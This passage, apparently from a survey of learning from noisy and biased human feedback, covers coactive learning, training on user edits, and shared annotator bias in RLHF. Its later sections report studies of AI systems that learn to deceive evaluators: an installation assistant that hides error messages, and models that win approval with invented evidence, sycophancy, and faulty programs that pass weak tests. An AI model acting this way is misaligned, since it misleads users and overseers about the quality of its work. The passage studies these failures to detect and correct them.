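Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether clicks reveal real improvements, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They took the results of a student's first query and moved to the top everything the student had clicked, including results of later queries on the same question. They then scored both rankings using relevance judgements from five other people. The new ranking was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and equally good in about 30%. In 88% of the ties, the student had clicked nothing or only the top result, so the ranking had not changed.

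Clicks remained informative when the students saw deliberately worse results, with the top ten in reverse order or the top two swapped. However, the published shares do not show whether the harmful 10% occurred at random or clustered on certain questions, so we cannot tell from them whether a system learning from these clicks would have a permanent loss.

Shivaswamy and Joachims next tested the perceptron on Yahoo search data with simulated users. In the noisy condition, the user looked at the top ten results and moved the five with the highest human relevance ratings to the top. This feedback was noisy because no linear utility could reproduce the ratings exactly, not because the user made random mistakes. Regret levelled off above zero, as the bound allows when slack persists. Over most of the run, the perceptron still did better than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method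 that was retrained at intervals on all the corrections. The perceptron experiment took about 30 minutes, and the support vector machine experiment took about 20 hours.

With noiseless feedback, regret was lower for α = 1 than for α = 0.1, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound, because α is only a minimum and many of the simulated corrections exceeded it.

The film experiment used a million ratings from MovieLens. Shivaswamy and Joachims derived features for 3,090 films from half of the users' ratings and simulated recommendations to the other half. In the noisy condition, a user answered each recommendation with a film rated one star higher, or with the same film if it already had the top rating. The researchers filled in missing ratings with rounded estimates. The perceptron again had lower regret than the support vector machine. In both experiments, the simulated users always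 followed the ratings, so neither experiment tested users who pick something they like less.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, used the same update to teach robot arms how to move objects, for example to keep a knife away from people. A user could pick a better movement from a ranked list or correct one point of the path. On some robots, the user could make this correction by guiding the arm by hand. Picking from the list automatically satisfies the first step of the proof, because the robot has already put its highest-scoring candidate on top. But guiding the arm can produce a movement the robot never considered.

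The main comparison was with an algorithm that treats every correction as the best possible movement. For each method, the table shows the expert rating of its top-ranked movement divided by the highest rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
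| Corrections treated as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Jain and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two methods to contradictory corrections. A user may correct a bad movement to a mediocre one and later correct the mediocre one to a good one. An algorithm that treats both corrected movements as optimal has to imitate the mediocre one as well as the good one, whereas the perceptron uses only the direction of each change. The methods also differ in how they fit the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contradictory corrections.

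In a study, five people trained a robot on ten checkout tasks. They needed about three choices from the list and two hand corrections per task, took 5.5 minutes on average, and rated the results 3.8 out of 5. This shows the method is practical, but five users are too few to measure how often people's corrections make a movement worse.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extended the idea to other kinds of correction, including instructions such as "avoid doors". The method turns each correction into a loss function and assumes that the action with the lowest loss closes at least a fraction α of the gap. Total regret then grows at most in proportion to √T/α. The assumption leaves out the slack, so what the paper calls "noisy" feedback may fall short of the best action but may never point to an action worse than the learner's. For the preference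 perceptron, the paper's general argument gives a bound that is useless because it grows with T, so the paper relies on the original proof instead.

### Edits to a language model's drafts

People often edit the emails or code a language model writes for them, so the developer gets these corrections for free. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) apply coactive learning to these edits. They assume only that the edited text is better than the draft, not that it is good enough to imitate. The method can also adapt a model to one person by using that person's edits. In experiments, their algorithm, CoRLL, worked even with weak and noisy feedback.

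*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training on a log of drafts and edits. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the edited texts. DPO treats each edited text as preferred to its draft. A developer could also use reinforcement learning to minimise the amount of editing.

Their theory does not require every edit to be an improvement. Let q(y′|y) be the probability that the user turns draft y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy, which keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the reference model. Misra and colleagues assume that

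q(y′|y) / q(y|y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

Users may thus make a text worse, but they make the reverse change more often, and the ratio between the two rates reflects how much better one text is. The two-output example fits this assumption if the ideal policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, since 40%/10% = 80%/20%.

Suppose the reference model has written 500 drafts of A and 500 of B. Users change 200 of the Bs to A and 50 of the As to B, which leaves 650 As and 350 Bs. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts teaches the model to produce A 65% of the time, however many drafts there are. DPO instead learns from the 250 changes, 80% of which favour A, and can recover the ideal policy. The published derivation omits a factor of 1/β at this step, so standard DPO gives exactly 80% only when β = 1.

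The theorems reflect this difference. Supervised fine-tuning gets within r of the ideal policy's performance, plus a remainder, with a number of edits proportional to 1/r². The remainder does not shrink with more data and is at most of the order of

(1 − γ) · D,

where D is the distance between the reference model and the ideal policy, and γ is the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal policy's most likely answer. If users often go straight to that answer, the remainder is small. For a long text, γ is probably close to zero, because many different wordings would do equally well.

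The bound for DPO has no such remainder, but it holds only if the data cover the relevant differences between texts. The number of edits it requires also rises steeply with the range of scores that the policy can express, as in the earlier bounds. Both theorems measure quality by how much users edit, so a wrong answer that users leave unedited counts as perfect.

Misra and colleagues tested the methods with a language model as the user. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy all of a hidden list of preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer style, and a partial user edited it to satisfy only some. The table gives the average amount of editing a thorough user then did on 200 new drafts, relative to the drafts' length.

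| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

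As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning did worse when the edits were partial. DPO suffered less from partial edits, but when the edits were thorough, users had to do more editing on summaries after DPO than with no training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions. The theory does not cover this problem. Training on the sum of the two losses worked far better on summaries than training on either loss alone.

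The bandit algorithm in the last row tries the three trained models on new requests and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never far behind the best method, which is useful if a developer does not know how thorough the users are. But the partial user omitted improvements and was not meant to introduce errors, so the experiment does not test misleading corrections.

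Users who do not edit a draft may still comment on it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such comments in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They found that training on what the comments said (for example, that the user wanted clarification), and not just on whether they were positive or negative, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. This may be partly because a comment, unlike an edit, leaves the system to write the improved answer itself.

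### Verbal advice that misleads

Advice can also guide which outputs a system tries next. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents CUPID, a method that helps a user find the most suitable of many language models. In each round, the user compares responses from two models and may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". Another language model identifies the candidates that fit the remark, and CUPID gives these a bonus when choosing what to show next.

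The bound on the harm from bad advice assumes that the system chooses one model per round. For each model, it has an interval that contains the model's true utility, and it picks the model with the highest sum of upper limit and bonus. Let κ be the best model's bonus minus the largest bonus of any other. The regret in that round is then at most

max(0, width − κ),

where width is the length of the chosen model's interval. This follows because a worse model can win only if its upper limit and bonus together match those of the best model. CUPID's bound has a further term for uncertainty about what the user wants, which Nguyen and colleagues expect to vanish as the system learns.

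Suppose the width is 0.3. Helpful advice with κ = 0.1 lowers the limit on regret to 0.2, and misleading advice with κ = −0.1 raises it to 0.4. Misleading advice does limited harm because it affects only which model the system tries. A false answer to a comparison can do more damage because it changes the utility estimates.

The limit applies to each round, so total regret can grow without bound. Misleading advice with κ = −0.1 adds at most 10 to total regret if it lasts 100 rounds, but up to 1,000 if it lasts 10,000. In the second case, average regret may stay 0.1 higher, much as it does with persistent slack in coactive learning.

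CUPID's bonus does not fade by itself either. With the published settings, it is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the models' scores. Suppose three models have true utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the system has learned them exactly. The standard deviation is 0.43, so the bonus is about 0.56. If the advice always favours the second model, its score rises to 1.36, and a system that picks one model per round would keep choosing it, losing 0.2 in utility each time. CUPID shows the top two models, so the user would still see the best one.

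Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with adversarial, unchanging and meaningless advice while it searched 37 models for the one best at mathematics. After at most ten rounds, the model it selected scored about 79 out of 100, compared with 72 and 59 for two other algorithms. Ten rounds are too few to show how much regret misleading advice would add over long use.

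## Check for feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction

If all annotators share an error, none stands out as unreliable, and more labels only reinforce the wrong learned reward. People may mistake padding for thoroughness, overestimate what a system can do, or see only part of what it did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also considers changes in annotators' state while they work, which can distort many labels in the same way. Methods that correct random noise cannot fix these errors, because they can't be identified from the labels alone.

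### An error that no flip rate describes

Suppose output A has a quality of 1.0 and no padding, while output B has a quality of 0.6 and one unit of padding. The padding is worthless, but annotators value it as much as 1.0 of quality. Annotators who judged only quality would prefer A in σ(1.0 − 0.6) ≈ 60% of comparisons. These annotators in effect compare 1.0 with 1.6, so they prefer A in only σ(1.0 − 1.6) ≈ 35%.

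Random flips cannot lower A's win rate to 35%. They move it from 60% towards 40%, and it reaches 40% only if every faithful label is reversed. But a developer who doesn't know the true qualities sees only the 35%, which a Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of −0.6 fits exactly. As with deliberate changes, rDPO makes the error worse. With an assumed ε of 0.2, it would learn a difference of −1.06, when the true difference is 0.4.

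The 95% interval for the learned difference runs from about −1.0 to −0.2 with 100 labels, and from −0.64 to −0.56 with 10,000. Two annotators agree slightly more often than faithful ones would (54% against 52%), so measuring agreement doesn't reveal the problem.

Knowing who gave each label helps only with the part of the bias that differs between people. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each annotator's bias into an average across annotators and a personal deviation, and proves that the reward implied by a policy can absorb the average but not the deviations. If half the annotators give 0.5 credit per unit of padding and the other half give 1.5, comparing the two groups reveals the difference of 1.0 but not that padding should get zero credit.

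Training can then amplify the bias. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β = 0.2, the trained policy chooses B with probability σ(0.6/0.2) = 95%, although only 65% of votes favoured it. A policy that can write longer answers may also add far more padding than any annotator saw.

Balancing the topics in a dataset does not necessarily help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses annotators who prefer answers that agree with the user over true ones. If two users hold opposite views on a question, these annotators may reward agreement with both. In an idealised case with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the sign of the annotators' bias on a prompt determines whether training makes the policy agree more or less often. The paper conjectures that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers.

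### Bias in ratings and in comparisons

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied whether comparisons are more robust to bias than ratings are. In the usual model, a rating is the true reward plus a fixed bias for that output plus noise. No amount of data can separate the reward from the bias, so if the bias makes a worse output rank highest, the best one cannot be identified.

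They therefore assume a milder bias, in which a person's average rating is an increasing function h of the true reward, so better outputs always get higher ratings on average. Their example is h(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1, which describes an annotator with extreme standards.

Even this bias slows learning from ratings, because squaring brings small rewards closer together. Rewards of 0.1 and 0, for example, become average ratings of 0.01 and 0. Ji and colleagues prove that when the average rating is r², the suboptimality gap may shrink only as fast as 1/n^(1/4) with n ratings, even when the data cover every output. With n unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons, it shrinks as 1/√n. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons.

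That result assumes that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. When Ji and colleagues gave both the same bias, the advantage of comparisons disappeared. In a problem with two outputs, ratings needed fewer samples than comparisons whenever the variance of the ratings' noise was at most 4, which is a very generous limit when average ratings are between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are probably less biased when comparing outputs than when rating them. This is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's bias.

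The padding example falls outside their theory because no increasing function of quality maps 1.0 to 1.0 and 0.6 to 1.6. Even a bias that preserves the order of rewards distorts the distances between them, which determine whether a gamble is worth taking. For example, a certain reward of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Squaring the rewards reduces the certain one to 0.36 but leaves the gamble's average at 0.5, so the gamble now looks better.

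### False beliefs about what the system can do

Annotators may judge behaviour by what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, learning from that preference may send it over the edge.

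Their bound on the harm uses the value of an action, which is the total reward that follows it, with rewards counting for less by a factor g at each later step. The ideal belief is one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs can produce. If an annotator's belief is wrong by δ about the value of one action in one situation, the trained policy earns at least

(total reward under the ideal belief) − δ/(1 − g).

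With δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 5 if g = 0.9 and at most 50 if g = 0.99. The theorem assumes that people compare single actions without random error, that the policy stores a separate choice for each situation, and that the trained policy follows every preference. When there are several false beliefs, the paper uses the largest δ in the same formula. But an annotator who overrates the worse action by δ and underrates the better one by δ can reverse a difference of almost 2δ, so the limit on the loss should then be twice as large.

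The labels do not reveal δ. A person who picks the cliff road may be in a hurry or may trust the car too much, and the recorded answer is the same either way.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that walks across a grid with cliffs and takes a random action with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, feedback from an annotator who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, while feedback from one who expected the agent to have perfect control led to −8.5. The correct belief led to the best return at three of the four probabilities tested. At 10%, however, the false belief in perfect control led to a return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the correct belief, which the theory does not explain.

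They also tested whether beliefs change the labels people give. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it crash into obstacles, and a third watched no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

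### Seeing only part of what happened

An annotator with accurate beliefs about the system may still miss what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees an incomplete record of events, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the rewards expected under that belief. The learner assumes the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same record, unlimited comparisons lead to a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks to the person.

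The paper's example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. If the user believes a clean log means a 90% chance of success, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, then the expected reward for a clean log is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| What the assistant does | True reward | Reward the user infers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and leaves a clean log | 1.0 | 0.8 |
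| Succeeds and fills the log with proof | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1.0 | 0.8 |

If the user judged faithfully, they would favour the hidden failure over the visible one 27% of the time, but they favour it 69% of the time. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It also learns to clutter the log after a success, accepting a penalty of 0.1 to make a better impression, which they call overjustification. They prove that a policy trained this way shows at least one of these behaviours if it is not truly optimal.

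A user who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would know how often a clean log hides a failure, so the gap between appearance and reality would disappear. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They also ask what a learner could recover if it knew the user's beliefs. The comparisons sometimes determine every reward up to a constant, but they can also leave enough ambiguity to allow arbitrarily bad policies. In the table, a clean success and a hidden failure produce the same log, so the learner can tell only from the labels that 0.9 times the reward for a clean success plus 0.1 times the reward for a hidden failure equals 0.8. Rewards of 1 and −1 satisfy this, but so do 0.5 and 3.5, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome.

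### Experiments with persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using models trained on human judgements, and programs using the two simplest tests of each task, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

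Thirty-five people then judged answers, with three minutes for each passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues compared these verdicts with answers established without time limits and, for the programs, with the results of full sets of tests. Training increased people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct.

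| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs often passed every test that people wrote. Adding judges would not have helped with the questions, because if each person independently has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of eleven will accept it 85% of the time.

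*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the original paper's training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

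Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the text again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased, so the newer model or other changes must also have mattered. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

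In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long texts and that real judges cannot check long passages in the time they have. That defence narrows the claim to cases where the judge cannot check the facts. The experiment supports Lang and colleagues' prediction that a model learns to look right in those cases, but it does not show how often this happens when the judge can check the facts.

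Two studies from 2026 tested people's reactions without training a model on them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether a model's answers were correct. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against.

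In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose true or false answers. False statements occurred in 51% of the language models' conversations and 49% of the human persuaders'. In one analysis that adjusted for other tactics, the odds of success were 1.83 times as high with flattery and 1.58 times as high with misleading statements. These associations may not be causal, and judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Still, the results suggest that flattery could win a response more votes than its content deserves.

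### Tests for a shared bias

Developers cannot detect an error shared across ordinary labels from those labels alone, so every test needs information from another source. If they suspect a particular feature, they can make pairs that differ only in that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for several features, collected human labels on the altered pairs, and compared them with 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models. This method can show whether a reward model relies on a feature more than people do.

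In the padding example, annotators would compare an answer with a padded copy. Faithful votes would split evenly, but if annotators give padding a credit of b, the padded copy gets a share q = σ(b) of the votes. Detecting this bias with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes roughly 2/(q − 1/2)² pairs. The last column adds the running example's random errors (s = 0.6).

| Undeserved credit b | Votes for the padded copy without random errors | Pairs needed without random errors | Pairs needed with random errors |
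|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 35 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 130 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 790 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 8,700 |

These figures assume one independent vote per pair. Ten people who each judge many copies of the same few answers provide less evidence. It is also hard to change only one feature, because extra sentences may make an answer clearer as well as longer. The votes show only that people reward padding, so someone still has to decide whether it should be rewarded.

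Better-equipped judges can find errors that nobody suspected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels and fact-checking to counter the preference for fluent wrong answers. On pairs like A and B, about 65 votes each from ordinary annotators and from judges who ignore padding would be enough to detect the difference between 35% and 60%. Expert judges also need time, the source text, or tools that let them check what the annotators could not. Even then, they may share the annotators' taste for long answers.

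Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled too. They also tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify faulty programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write faulty programs in response to a hidden cue, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their own experiment.

Later outcomes don't depend on the judge's impression. The user of the installation assistant could try to run the software the next day. If 10% of clean logs hide a failure, checking 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. For programs, a full set of tests can serve the same purpose. The tasks used by Wen and colleagues had 34 tests on average, whereas people wrote two or three. But many outputs have no clear outcome, and others show their effects only after months, when it is hard to say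 what caused them. Outcomes also exist only for outputs that somebody used, so they reveal little about the rejected ones.

### When a known bias can be corrected

A developer who knows the undeserved credit b can include it when fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which keeps it out of the learned reward r. If b is fixed at 1.0 per unit of padding, fitting r to the labels gives A the correct advantage of 0.4. A consistent bias can therefore be corrected, but the developer needs evidence other than these labels to determine b.

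Measuring the bias takes more data than detecting it. With 100 single-feature pairs, the 95% margin of error for a credit of 1.0 is about ±0.44, so A's corrected advantage of 0.4 could still have the wrong sign. The margin falls to ±0.4 with about 120 pairs and to ±0.14 with 1,000. If the labels also contain random flips, an estimate that ignores them will understate the credit.

The correction also assumes that annotators give padding the same credit for every task and at every length. They may reward it in essays but not in recipes, or reward the first extra paragraph but penalize the tenth. A trained policy may write responses of lengths that the test pairs didn't include, so developers should repeat the test on its outputs.

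Correcting for annotators' false beliefs and missing observations requires a model of what they thought had happened or would happen. Lang and colleagues report small experiments in which modelling the missing observations improved the result. They also prove that the approach still works with some error in that model, but it cannot remove the ambiguity between events that look the same. Showing the user whether the installation succeeded would remove that ambiguity.

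Dandekar and colleagues similarly recommend changing the belief instead of adjusting the labels, by showing annotators what the current system does before they judge it. The examples must be representative, because showing only the system's best behavior would shift the labels just as easily, in the direction the developer prefers.
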